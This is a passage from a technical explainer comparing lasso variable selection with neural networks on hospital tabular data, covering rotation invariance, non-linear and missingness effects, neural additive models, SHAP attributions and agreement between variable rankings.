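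The starting weights must also be very small. With the squared form above, $\alpha$ must be exponentially small to guarantee a nearly minimal L1 norm, although in deeper versions a moderately small $\alpha$ is enough. Woodworth and colleagues also trained ordinary non-linear networks and found that standard starting weights put them right at the edge of the kernel regime. In that regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model on fixed random features, and the L1 bias is absent.

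Two follow-up studies found that the bias also depends on factors other than the scale of the starting weights. For classification, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) found that training without a time limit eventually produces the L1-like bias even from large starting weights, so the stopping time also matters. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) showed that an imbalance between a unit's input and output weights pushes a diagonal network towards the kernel regime. By its formula, making one weight 19 times the other has the same effect as multiplying their product by about 9.5.

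The proof's most important assumption is that each column has its own unit, which gives the network separate weights for each variable from the start. The proof does not cover fully connected layers, in which every neuron mixes the columns.

### The average gradient outer product

A theory that does deal with fully connected layers uses a matrix of slopes. For a function $f$ and patients $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the average gradient outer product is

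$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}.$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ lists how fast the output changes with each input variable for patient $i$. Each diagonal entry of $A$ is therefore the average squared slope for one variable, and each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two slopes. A variable that does not affect the function's output has a row and a column of zeros.

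For the lasso's log-odds in the first section, $0.9x_1+0.5x_2$ with $x_1$ for age and $x_2$ for visits, the slopes are the same for every patient and

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.81&0.45\\0.45&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

A non-linear function requires averaging. Take $f=\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$, and suppose that the four combinations of positive and negative values are equally common. The slopes are $(1,1)$ when both variables are positive, $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ when only one is, and $(0,0)$ when neither is. Averaging the four outer products gives

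$$A=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\frac14\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.25\\0.25&0.50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that training makes $W^{\top}W$ proportional to $A$, where $W$ is the matrix of first-layer weights. They made the same claim for deeper layers. Later versions of the claim allow a power of $A$, such as its square root. Each diagonal entry of $W^{\top}W$ is the sum of the squared weights on one input variable, so the claim implies that the first layer gives large weights to the variables that the output is sensitive to and small weights to the rest.

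The main evidence comes from 121 small tables with an average of about 29 columns. In networks with five hidden layers, the median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. The researchers started the first-layer weights near zero and subtracted these starting weights before comparing the matrices. Both steps make the learned pattern easier to see than in a standard network. Their proofs cover only networks trained one layer at a time under special conditions.

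Even a perfect match would not show which variables the output is sensitive to, because the claim relates a network's weights to its own predictions. In one of the team's experiments on photographs, a network trained to detect lipstick relied mainly on a small part of the image, but that part was the eyes, which few people would have chosen. Replacing the lips with another person's reduced accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%.

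Work from 2025 has weakened the claim and partly explained it. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) uses the second function above as a counterexample. A network with the two neurons $\max(0,x_1)$ and $\max(0,x_2)$ computes it exactly, and its $W^{\top}W$ is the identity matrix. No positive power of $A$ is proportional to the identity, because $A$ stretches the direction $(1,1)$ three times as much as the direction $(1,-1)$. Wider networks that fit the same function can satisfy the claim. The example also exposes a weakness in the evidence from the 121 tables. The entries of $W^{\top}W$ (1, 0, 0, 1) and $A$ (0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50) have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1, so even a perfect correlation doesn't establish proportionality.

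Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, call the original claim an educated guess and construct training settings where it fails badly. They replace it with a relation that follows from the definition of convergence. Suppose training includes weight decay, a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the weights, and has reached a point where the gradient is zero. The pull of the penalty must then exactly balance the pull of the data, which for a single first-layer weight means

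$$W_{kj}=-\frac{1}{N\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_{ik}\,x_{ij}.$$

Here $\delta_{ik}$ is the rate at which patient $i$'s loss changes with neuron $k$'s total. The lasso's threshold keeps the coefficients of weakly associated variables at exactly zero, but under weight decay the weight is proportional to this sum, however small. In any finite sample, an uninformative column has some chance association with the errors, so weight decay shrinks its weights but almost never makes them zero.

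Of the first section's two networks that compute $0.9x_1+0.5x_2$ exactly, only one has a first layer that matches $A$ up to a constant factor. The four-neuron version has $W^{\top}W$ equal to four times the identity, and no rescaling of its neurons would make it match. The version whose two neurons hold only the risk score has $W^{\top}W=2A$. Tansley and colleagues prove a related result about the first layer during training, for networks with no non-linear function between layers. If adjacent layers start with suitably balanced weights and the network has a single output, the first-layer matrix has rank 1 throughout training, so every neuron computes a multiple of the same risk score. Without balanced starting weights, weight decay brings the layers into balance as training continues.

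In that situation, no first-layer neuron would be specific to age or to visits. The network would be sparse in a sense, because it would use one direction instead of two. Tracking would also be impossible, because a direction can combine any number of columns.

### Why a standard MLP treats columns and mixtures alike

A procedure is rotation-invariant if rotating the data changes none of its predictions. Rotating a table means replacing its columns with new ones that are perpendicular mixtures of the old, such as

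$$u=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The distances between patients stay the same and no information is lost, but each new column means "age and visits together" or "age relative to visits".

This rotation changes the lasso penalty. If the log-odds are $0.9x_1$, the L1 norm of the coefficients is 0.9. In the rotated table the same function is $0.64u+0.64v$, with an L1 norm of 1.27, so its lasso penalty is larger. The sum of squares is 0.81 in both tables, so a squared penalty does not favor the original columns.

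The rotation is a matrix $R$ with $R^{\top}R = I$, which maps each patient's record $x$ to $Rx$. Suppose one MLP trains on the original table, starting from first-layer weights $W$, and a second trains on the rotated table, starting from $WR^{\top}$.

1. At the start, both networks give every neuron the same total, because $WR^{\top}Rx=Wx$. Their activations, predictions and errors are therefore identical.
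2. The gradient for the first layer is a sum of error signals multiplied by inputs. With $Rx$ in place of $x$, it becomes the original gradient multiplied by $R^{\top}$.
3. After one step of size $\eta$, the second network's weights are $WR^{\top}-\eta GR^{\top}=(W-\eta G)R^{\top}$, where $G$ is the first network's gradient. The relation between the two networks is intact, so the argument repeats for every later step.
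4. If the entries of $W$ are independent normal draws with mean zero and equal variance, $WR^{\top}$ has the same distribution as $W$. The second network's start is then just as likely as the first's, and the rotated table yields the same distribution of predictions.

The argument still holds with weight decay and early stopping. It also holds when the first layer starts at zero, because $0\cdot R^{\top}=0$. The near-zero start in the experiments of Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore gives the network no preference for columns. Their matrix has no such preference either, because rotating the inputs rotates both $A$ and $W^{\top}W$ by the same $R$. The argument does not apply to diagonal networks, because their wiring treats each column separately.

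Common training choices slightly break the rotational symmetry. The Adam optimiser rescales the step for each weight separately, and many software packages draw starting weights from a uniform distribution, whose shape changes under rotation. An L1 penalty on the first layer would break the symmetry more strongly. The proof therefore applies to an idealised MLP, and experiments are needed to measure how closely a real one matches it.

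### Ng's theorem

Andrew Ng proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (2004) that, in the worst case, the number of training examples any rotation-invariant learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant variables. He also showed that for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant variables is sufficient, if a few variables are enough to predict well.

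The growth is linear because the learner cannot favour simple rules about single columns. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever creatinine is above some level. A rotation-invariant learner that could find this rule from a handful of patients could find every rotated version from equally few, including thresholds on all weighted mixtures of the columns. But when there are fewer patients than columns, some mixture can reproduce almost any pattern of outcomes in the training set, so the data cannot identify the right mixture.

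The pneumonia table has 46 columns and the heart failure table has 3,338. If the number of patients needed is proportional to the number of columns, it rises by a factor of about 73 between the two tables, whereas if it is proportional to the logarithm, it roughly doubles. The constants are unknown, so these growth rates don't give the number of patients that a particular hospital needs. The lower bound also applies to the least favourable distribution of data. Many columns in a real hospital table overlap, so the patients may vary mainly along far fewer directions than there are columns, and the problem may be easier than the column count suggests. The theorem gives little reason to doubt an MLP trained on the pneumonia table, but more reason to doubt one trained on the heart failure table.

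Both of Ng's results are about accurate prediction. An accurate lasso can still include the diuretic, and a network that meets the data requirement can predict well while giving small weights to hundreds of useless columns.

### Adding and removing uninformative columns

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tested this account on real tables, with training sets of at most 10,000 rows. They compared models built from decision trees with several networks, including a ResNet (an MLP with shortcut connections between layers).

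They first removed columns, starting with those that a random forest ranked as least important. Gradient-boosted trees lost little accuracy when up to half the columns were gone. Trees trained only on the removed columns did poorly, so most of those columns were uninformative rather than copies of the ones that remained. Removing them narrowed the gap between the ResNet and the better models. The researchers then added columns of random normal noise unrelated to the outcome, and the gap widened.

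Next they rotated the tables at random. Only the ResNet's accuracy stayed about the same, so the small departures from perfect symmetry in its training apparently had little effect. The other models lost enough accuracy to reverse the ranking, putting the networks ahead of the trees. When the team removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, these models lost less accuracy. This fits well with Ng's explanation that the original columns carry useful information about which distinctions matter, and that an MLP has no built-in way to exploit it.

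The benchmark's choice of tables limits its relevance to the comparison with a lasso. It excluded tables with more than one column per ten rows, where irrelevant variables should do the most harm. It also excluded tables on which logistic regression came within 5% of a standard ResNet and a standard tree model, which are the cases where a linear selection would be a good guide to the outcome. The experiments measured accuracy, so although they suggest that MLPs do not completely ignore useless columns, they do not show how much any individual prediction depends on those columns.

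Learning which directions matter seems to improve accuracy only modestly, on average, across many small tables. Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared kernel regression, which predicts from similarity between cases, with versions that learn to reweight the inputs using either the gradient matrix or their own alternative. On 120 tables, average accuracy was 83.71% without reweighting, 85.10% with the gradient matrix and 85.22% with the alternative.

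### Sparse initial weights

If the symmetry is part of the problem, initializing the weights differently might help. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) gave each first-layer neuron non-zero initial weights for only a few randomly chosen columns, then let training change all the weights. A rotation would spread those few weights over many columns, so step 4 of the argument above no longer applies.

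Their theory concerns sparse parity, an artificial task in which the outcome depends on whether an even or odd number of $k$ relevant yes-or-no variables are "on". With 50 columns, two of them relevant, and ten non-zero weights per neuron, about one neuron in 27 starts connected to both relevant columns by chance. Such a neuron has fewer irrelevant columns to rule out, so it needs fewer examples to pick out the relevant ones. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 37 of these neurons, which is why width helps. In their parity experiments, two non-zero weights per neuron worked best.

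Edelman and colleagues then trained MLPs on 16 tabular classification datasets from the benchmark of Grinsztajn and colleagues, using fractions of the data to imitate small samples. Wider networks almost always performed better. Sparse starting weights helped on some datasets, most clearly when the training set was orders of magnitude smaller than the original, and a few of the resulting networks beat tuned random forests. Edelman and colleagues describe these results on real data as preliminary.

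Better accuracy on small samples would be consistent with the network relying on fewer columns, but those columns need not be closer to the ones a lasso selects. In a parity task with two or more relevant variables, no single column correlates with the outcome, so a lasso on the original columns has nothing to select, while a successful network must use all the relevant columns. Sparse initialization also ties each neuron to particular columns. That might make tracking more likely than in a standard MLP, although the association may not persist through training.

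## Which predictive patterns does a linear selection miss?

The lasso drops a variable when a linear term for it adds too little to the prediction. Often the variable carries no information, or another column already carries the same information, as with haemoglobin and haematocrit. But a variable can predict the outcome strongly and have no overall slope, as in the parity task at the end of the previous section. An MLP can learn such a relation, so a variable that the network uses and the lasso drops is not necessarily noise.

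### U-shaped effects

Many laboratory values are dangerous at both ends. Let $x$ be a standardised laboratory value with a symmetric distribution, and suppose that a patient's risk score is $x^2$. The slope of the best straight line is

$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,x^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=E[x^3]=0,$$

because patients at $x$ and at $-x$ cancel out. The same symmetry makes the best coefficient zero in a logistic regression when the log-odds depend on $x^2$. Apart from chance patterns in the sample, the lasso has no reason to keep this variable, even though it determines the risk completely.

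Two rectifier neurons, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, can capture most of the effect. Their sum is the V-shaped function $|x|$, and if $x$ is normally distributed, the best-fitting V explains 88% of the variance of $x^2$. More neurons with different thresholds would fit the curve more closely. Each of the two neurons has a correlation with $x$ of 0.86 in absolute value. A second-layer neuron that adds them has a correlation of exactly zero with $x$, even though it depends only on $x$.

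The linear effect of a U-shaped risk cancels exactly only if the risk is lowest at the mean. For a standardized, normally distributed variable with risk $(x-c)^2=x^2-2cx+c^2$, the best slope is $-2c$. If the risk is lowest half a standard deviation below the mean, the slope is 1 and the lasso will probably keep the variable, but the line explains only a third of the variance in risk. A patient two standard deviations below the mean has above-average risk, yet the line predicts a risk far below average. A comparison of selected sets would count this variable as an agreement between the lasso and the network, although the two models place some patients on opposite sides of the average risk.

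A single linear term for white blood cell count can't capture that both low and high counts predict worse survival than normal ones. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Among those who had the test, three-year survival was 94.3% after a normal count, 86.7% after a low one and 87.9% after a high one. Low counts can come from bone marrow failure or cancer treatment, and high ones from infection or leukaemia.

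### Variables that matter only in combination

Suppose two independent variables $a$ and $b$ are each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the risk depends only on their product.

| $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 10% |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 10% |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 30% |

The average risk is 20% whether $a$ is 1 or −1, and the same is true of $b$. Neither variable has any effect singly, so the lasso has nothing to select. A network needs only two neurons, since

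$$ab=\max(0,\,a+b)+\max(0,\,-a-b)-1.$$

These are the first two neurons of the four-neuron network in the first section, but the output here takes their sum rather than their difference, so it recovers an interaction instead of a linear effect.

Pure interactions like this one are probably rare in medicine. It is more common for two findings to be worse together than their separate effects would suggest. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023) reports examples from intensive care, where the fitted risk of death rose when a high white cell count was combined with low platelets, and when slow clotting (a raised INR) was combined with low oxygen saturation. Each of these four variables could easily have its own slope, so a lasso might select them all and still miss the extra risk of the combinations.

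How much of an interaction a linear model misses depends on how common the diagnoses involved are. Suppose two independent diagnoses, coded 0 or 1, raise the risk only when a patient has both. The best linear combination explains two thirds of the variance of the joint effect if half the patients have each diagnosis, but only 18% if a tenth do. Most diagnosis codes are rarer than that. But even when a tenth of patients have each diagnosis, only one in a hundred has both, so a deep network also has few cases from which to learn the effect.

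### How the table's preparation changes the gap

The lasso is linear in the columns it receives, so an analyst can help it capture these patterns by adding columns. The U-shaped effect becomes linear in a column containing $x^2$, and the interaction becomes linear in a column containing $ab$. Separate 0/1 columns for "low" and "high" also capture the U-shaped effect. Given the survival rates for white cell counts above, an unpenalised logistic regression on those two columns alone would give coefficients for death of about 0.93 for a low count and 0.82 for a high one. Both are large enough for a lasso to select the columns in any sizeable sample.

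On wide tables, interactions are much harder to add to the lasso than curves are. Squares and bins add only a few columns per variable, but products add one for every pair of columns. The pneumonia table with 46 columns has 1,035 possible pairs, and the heart failure table with 3,338 columns has about 5.6 million. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients and a threshold of 0.10, a column of pure noise passes the threshold about 0.16% of the time. If the products were uncorrelated noise, one or two of the 1,035 would enter the model by chance, compared with roughly 8,700 of the 5.6 million. A stronger penalty would keep out these noise products, but also the weaker real effects.

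Medical researchers often leave out even simple terms that would let effects curve. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* (Ma, Dhiman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 118 studies published in July 2020. One hundred of them neither reported checking whether effects were linear nor used a method that allows curves. Of these 100, 38 modelled the effect of every continuous variable as a straight line, 40 divided all continuous variables into categories, and 22 did some of each.

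Splitting a variable into categories doesn't always capture a U-shaped effect. Of the 67 studies in the review that used categories, 40 split variables into just two groups. If a symmetric U is cut at its midpoint, both groups have the same average risk, so the split misses the effect entirely, just as a straight line would. Small samples may explain part of why studies used so few groups. The median study had only four outcome events, such as deaths or complications, for each coefficient it considered, which is little data for estimating the extra coefficients that more groups would add.

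### Missing results and the timing of tests

A hospital table also indirectly records what clinicians were worried about, since sicker patients have more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. On a standard scale of physical health, where a higher class means a sicker patient, those in class 4 had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in class 1.

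Agniel and colleagues found that for 233 of 272 laboratory tests, the mere presence of an order was associated with three-year survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients with an order usually had lower survival, but for 22 tests they had higher survival. These 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

They then compared the result of each test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and, where a patient had an earlier test of the same type, the interval between the two. Their best-known finding is that, in models with two consecutive tests, timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%). This excludes 36 tests for which neither helped. In models with a single test, the numerical result and the hour of the day were the best single predictor about equally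 often (106 and 104 of 248 tests). For readmission within 30 days, timing was the better predictor for a larger share of tests in the two-test models (56 of 70, or 80%).

Patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, lower than the 93.0% of patients with a low count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order the test in the middle of the night unless someone is ill. Night-time tests are also more likely to involve inpatients, which explained part of the association between timing and survival, but not all. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one type of test at a time, so their results do not show how much timing would improve predictions from a full table of diagnoses and drugs. The records are also from 2001 to 2006, and ordering habits differ between hospitals.

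A network has no advantage over a linear model if the table contains no information about timing, since neither model can use missing data. It has an advantage when the information is there but in a form that a linear model can't use well. For example, an hour column running from 0 to 23 puts 11 pm and midnight at opposite ends of the scale, and a single slope cannot make them similar.

Missing results cause the same problem when an analyst fills the gaps with a fixed number. Suppose the gaps in a standardised column receive the mean, which is 0, and patients without a result have lower risk because nobody thought they needed the test. A straight line cannot dip at one point. Three neurons can:

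$$\max(0,\,x+0.1)-2\max(0,\,x)+\max(0,\,x-0.1).$$

This expression equals 0.1 at $x=0$ and zero whenever $x$ is at least 0.1 away from 0. An output weight of −5 therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.5 at the filled-in value and does not change them for most measured values. Patients whose measured result lies near the mean also get a reduction, whether or not it is warranted. A network can more easily separate a fill-in value from measured values when it is far outside the normal range, and the next section includes a network that appears to have treated a cholesterol of zero as a sign of missing data.

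A missingness indicator, a column that is 1 when a result is absent and 0 otherwise, lets the lasso use the same signal directly. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) added an indicator for each of 36 laboratory tests in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from another Boston hospital. They filled the gaps with plausible values and fitted a lasso to predict death. Indicators made up 43% to 49% of the selected variables on the first two days of intensive care and 60% or more on the third.

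Half of the candidates were indicators, so the figures for the first two days mean that the lasso kept indicators at about the same rate as test results. The higher share on the third day fits Sharafoddini and colleagues' explanation that most patients get the same tests on arrival, while the choice of later tests depends more on the patient's condition. A logistic regression on the indicators alone predicted death within 30 days of leaving intensive care with an AUC of 0.68. Doctors order some tests as a panel, so the indicators for those tests are nearly identical, and the lasso's choice among them is as arbitrary as its choice between haemoglobin and haematocrit.

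### The shapes that neural additive models learn

A neural additive model makes these curves visible. It gives each input variable its own small network and adds up their outputs,

$$\text{log-odds}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p),$$

so a plot of $f_j$ shows exactly how variable $j$ affects the prediction. The basic version can learn any curve in a single variable but no interactions. It therefore sits between the lasso and an MLP.

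Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, trained a neural additive model to predict death in intensive care from 17 variables in MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the same database. A linear model would fit several of the learned shapes reasonably well. Risk rose with age, fastest after 80, and fell steadily with higher scores on a coma scale, which mean the patient is more alert. A linear model would fit the shapes for blood pressure and bilirubin poorly. Risk was lowest at a systolic blood pressure near 120 and rose on both sides. Risk was low at normal levels of bilirubin, a marker of liver trouble, climbed when levels passed 15 to 20, and dropped again above 50, possibly because patients with such extreme values receive intensive treatment.

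Filling in missing values created one of the shapes. Risk dipped suddenly at 332 on the ratio that measures how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Most patients had never had this ratio measured, and their missing values were replaced with the mean, 332. The dip is a real-data example of the pattern that the three neurons above produce.

Nearly all of the deep network's advantage over logistic regression seems to come from curves in single variables, including artefacts such as the dip at 332. Logistic regression scored 0.791, the additive model 0.830 and an unrestricted deep network 0.832. These scores are described in the paper as areas under the precision-recall curve, which differs from the AUC defined earlier, so the comparison between models matters more than the level. Interactions may still exist in the data, because gradient-boosted trees scored 0.844 and a purely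 additive tree-based model scored 0.835. That difference of 0.009 is slightly larger than the standard deviation of either score across the five test folds (0.006 and 0.007).

The difference was smaller in a study of surgery. In *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network*, Lee, Samad and colleagues (2021) predicted death in hospital for 59,985 patients. The additive network and logistic regression mostly agreed on the direction of each effect, but for average blood pressure in the last ten minutes of the operation, the network learned a curve, while the regression fitted a straight line. The AUC was 0.921 for the network and 0.912 for the regression, with widely overlapping confidence intervals, and the regression did better on average precision, a measure that gives more weight to the few patients who died. The two models may have performed similarly partly because the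 table already included the minutes each patient's blood pressure had spent below each of six thresholds, which gave the regression a direct measure of dangerously low pressure. Lee and colleagues note that binning blood pressure would let a logistic regression represent risk at both extremes.

### Variables chosen by a network and by the lasso

If curved relationships and interactions seriously hindered the lasso, a network that selects variables should find many that the lasso misses. *ENNS* (Yang and Maiti, 2021) compared the two on simulated data, where the relevant variables are known. Yang and Maiti generated 10,000 independent columns, passed the first 2, 5 or 10 through a random network with four hidden layers, and used its output as the outcome. Each method had to select exactly as many variables as were used to generate the outcome.

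Their method starts with no variables and adds one at a time, choosing the variable whose first-layer weights would change the loss fastest. ENNS repeats this on bootstrap samples and keeps the variables that recur, much like stability selection. The table gives the average number of correct variables, out of 10, over 101 repetitions.

| Simulation | ENNS | Network selection without resampling | Lasso |
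|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical outcome, weak signal | 9.25 | 8.77 | 9.62 |
| Yes-or-no outcome, weak signal | 8.04 | 5.95 | 5.76 |
| Yes-or-no outcome, normal signal | 8.38 | 7.43 | 7.47 |
| Yes-or-no outcome, strong signal | 9.90 | 9.47 | 9.23 |

Yang and Maiti conclude that ENNS outperformed the other methods throughout, but the lasso was ahead in the first row of their table. The third column shows that without resampling, the network's selections were about as accurate as the lasso's. Most of ENNS's advantage therefore appears to come from resampling, which the lasso did not get. A fairer test would have compared ENNS with stability selection.

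The linear method probably did well, even though a deep network had generated the outcome, because a random network seldom produces a perfectly balanced U or a pure interaction. Most relevant variables therefore keep some slope, which is enough for the lasso to select them. However, the simulation has little in common with a hospital table, because its columns were independent and had no missing values. The study's real datasets were gene measurements from 71 and 102 samples, for which nobody knows the correct variables. ENNS is also designed to select variables, so its selections are weak evidence of which inputs an ordinary MLP would use.

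### How often these effects are large enough to matter

We don't have a reliable count of how often non-linear relationships occur in clinical tables, mainly because so few researchers check for them. In the review by Ma and colleagues, 18 of the 118 studies checked for curves or used methods that allow them, and 10 of those 18 kept a non-linear term in the final model. Researchers may be more likely to check when they already suspect a curve, and with only 18 studies, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters.

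A straight line sometimes describes the relationship between a predictor and the outcome adequately. In *PAI-1, MMP-9, and NLR combined with NIHSS*, a study of stroke outcomes, all four continuous predictors passed a test for linearity. *Development and internal validation of a nomogram to predict perioperative hypothermia* found no strong evidence of meaningful nonlinearity for age, body mass index or operating time. With few patients, however, such tests can miss moderate nonlinearity.

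The medical examples suggest that curved relationships and informative missing values are common enough to check for in any table of laboratory values and vital signs, particularly from intensive care. Effects that leave a variable with no linear slope are probably much rarer. An auditor can test for these patterns by giving the lasso squared terms, bins and missingness indicators, and counting each derived column as its source variable, so that squared creatinine counts as creatinine. If the network relies on a variable that this expanded lasso still drops, an interaction is a more plausible explanation than before, but the cause could also be a near-duplicate column or noise in the network.

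## Do networks and lasso models rank the same clinical variables highest?

To compare the two models, researchers rank a lasso's variables by the size of their coefficients and a network's variables with attribution methods, which score how much each one contributed to a prediction. In the published comparisons on patient data, the two rankings often share their first few variables and differ further down. But most of these studies changed both the model and the scoring method, and changing the method alone can reorder the variables. The attribution scores also describe only inputs and outputs, so they don't show whether any single neuron tracks a variable.

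### From a network to a ranking

SHAP, the best-known attribution method, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout among players. Schlegel (2026), in *Predicting Heart Disease*, gives the formula for the score of variable $j$ in one patient's prediction, here with $T$ for a set of other variables:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq\{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[f(T\cup\{j\})-f(T)\big].$$

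The term $f(T)$ is the model's average output when only the variables in $T$ are known. The difference in brackets is how much that average changes when variable $j$ is also known, and the fraction averages this change over every possible order of revealing the variables. A patient's scores add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. A table with 46 columns has about 70 trillion subsets, so software approximates the sum.

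For a linear model with independent inputs, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean. If the log-odds are $0.9x_1+0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ is standardised age and $x_2$ is standardised visit count, the SHAP values are $0.9x_1$ and $0.5x_2$. A patient one standard deviation above the mean in age and two above it in visits gets 0.9 for age and 1.0 for visits, so visits rank first for this patient although age has the larger coefficient. A ranking for the whole hospital usually averages the absolute SHAP values over patients.

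SHAP also credits variables that matter only in combination. In the earlier example, the risk is 30% when two variables have the same sign, 10% when their signs differ, and 20% on average. Learning the first variable leaves the prediction at 20%, and learning the second changes it by 10 percentage points. SHAP averages over both orders, so each variable gets 5 points for every patient, whereas the lasso gives both a coefficient of zero.

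Deep Taylor decomposition works only on neural networks. It starts from the output and works back one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's score among the inputs to that neuron. Under a common rule, the shares are proportional to the inputs' positive contributions. For example, if a neuron has a score of 0.6 and the positive contributions are 2 from age and 1 from visits, age gets 0.4 and visits gets 0.2. Scores under this rule are never negative, so they can't show that a variable lowers the risk.

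Ablation is a cruder method that sets a variable to zero and records how much the prediction changes. Permutation importance is similar, but it shuffles one column among the test patients. It also measures how much accuracy the model loses, whereas the first three methods measure how much the output changes.

These differences can change how variables rank even within a single lasso. Suppose a lasso gives equal standardised coefficients to a normally distributed laboratory value and a diagnosis code that 1% of patients have. Permutation importance in a linear regression with independent columns would also be equal for the two. The mean absolute SHAP value, however, is four times larger for the laboratory value, because the code is close to its average for 99% of patients. An analyst who compares lasso coefficients with a network's SHAP values could therefore find different rankings even if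 the network had learned exactly the lasso's function.

### Scoring the agreement between two rankings

Raw scores from different methods are not on a common scale. *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025), which sets lasso coefficients beside SHAP values from networks, compares ranks for this reason. Two common measures come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the top $k$ variables in two rankings, feature agreement is

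$$\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k},$$

and rank agreement is the number of variables that hold the same position in both lists, again divided by $k$. Here is an invented example with $k=5$.

| Rank | Lasso | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | Age |
| 2 | Hospital visits | Creatinine |
| 3 | Creatinine | Hospital visits |
| 4 | Heart failure | Heart failure |
| 5 | Potassium | Sodium |

The lists share four variables, so feature agreement is 0.8. Only age and heart failure hold the same position, so rank agreement is 0.4. Sign agreement counts a shared variable only if it moves the prediction in the same direction in both models. If higher creatinine raised the predicted risk in one model and lowered it in the other, sign agreement would be 0.6.

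Some agreement is expected by chance, as it was for selected sets. Two random top-five lists from a table of $p$ columns have an expected feature agreement of $5/p$, which is 0.11 for 46 columns and 0.71 for seven. An agreement of 0.8 would therefore be impressive with 46 columns but only slightly better than chance with seven.

### Two Queensland hospitals

*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison on hospital records, using two Australian datasets. The first covers inpatient stays at Queensland Children's Hospital from 2015 to 2018 and includes demographics, previous stays, medications and pathology data. The outcome was readmission within 30 days. The second covers adult wards at Princess Alexandra Hospital from January 2016 to January 2018 and includes vital signs, age, gender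 and length of stay. The outcome was a red-flag alert for deterioration within the next eight hours.

On each dataset they used a lasso, gradient-boosted trees and a deep network with convolutional layers rather than an MLP. They ranked the lasso's variables by coefficient and used SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition for the other two models. They don't specify which method they used for which model, but deep Taylor decomposition applies only to networks, so the SHAP lists probably describe the boosted trees.

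| Outcome | Rank | Lasso coefficients | SHAP | Deep Taylor decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 1 | Previous inpatient stays | Previous inpatient stays | Previous inpatient stays |
| | 2 | Previous inpatient stays, squared | Number of unique pathology tests | Emergency department presentations |
| | 3 | Number of unique pathology tests | Elective status: not assigned | Age |
| | 4 | Admission source: broader | Length of stay | Previous inpatient stays, squared |
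| | 5 | Elective status: not assigned | Planned the same day | Elective status: emergency |
| Deterioration | 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| | 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| | 3 | Systolic pressure, count | Systolic pressure | Number of measured events |
| | 4 | Respiratory rate, count | Number of recorded vital signs | Number of recorded vital signs |
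| | 5 | Diastolic pressure | Minimum oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation |

For readmission, the lasso and the network have two of their top five variables in common, and one of them is the square of the other. For deterioration, they share only oxygen saturation, which is second on one list and fifth on the other. Rank agreement, the fraction of variables that hold the same position on both lists, is 0.2 for readmission and zero for deterioration. Brankovic and colleagues describe the agreement across all their comparisons as generally poor to moderate.

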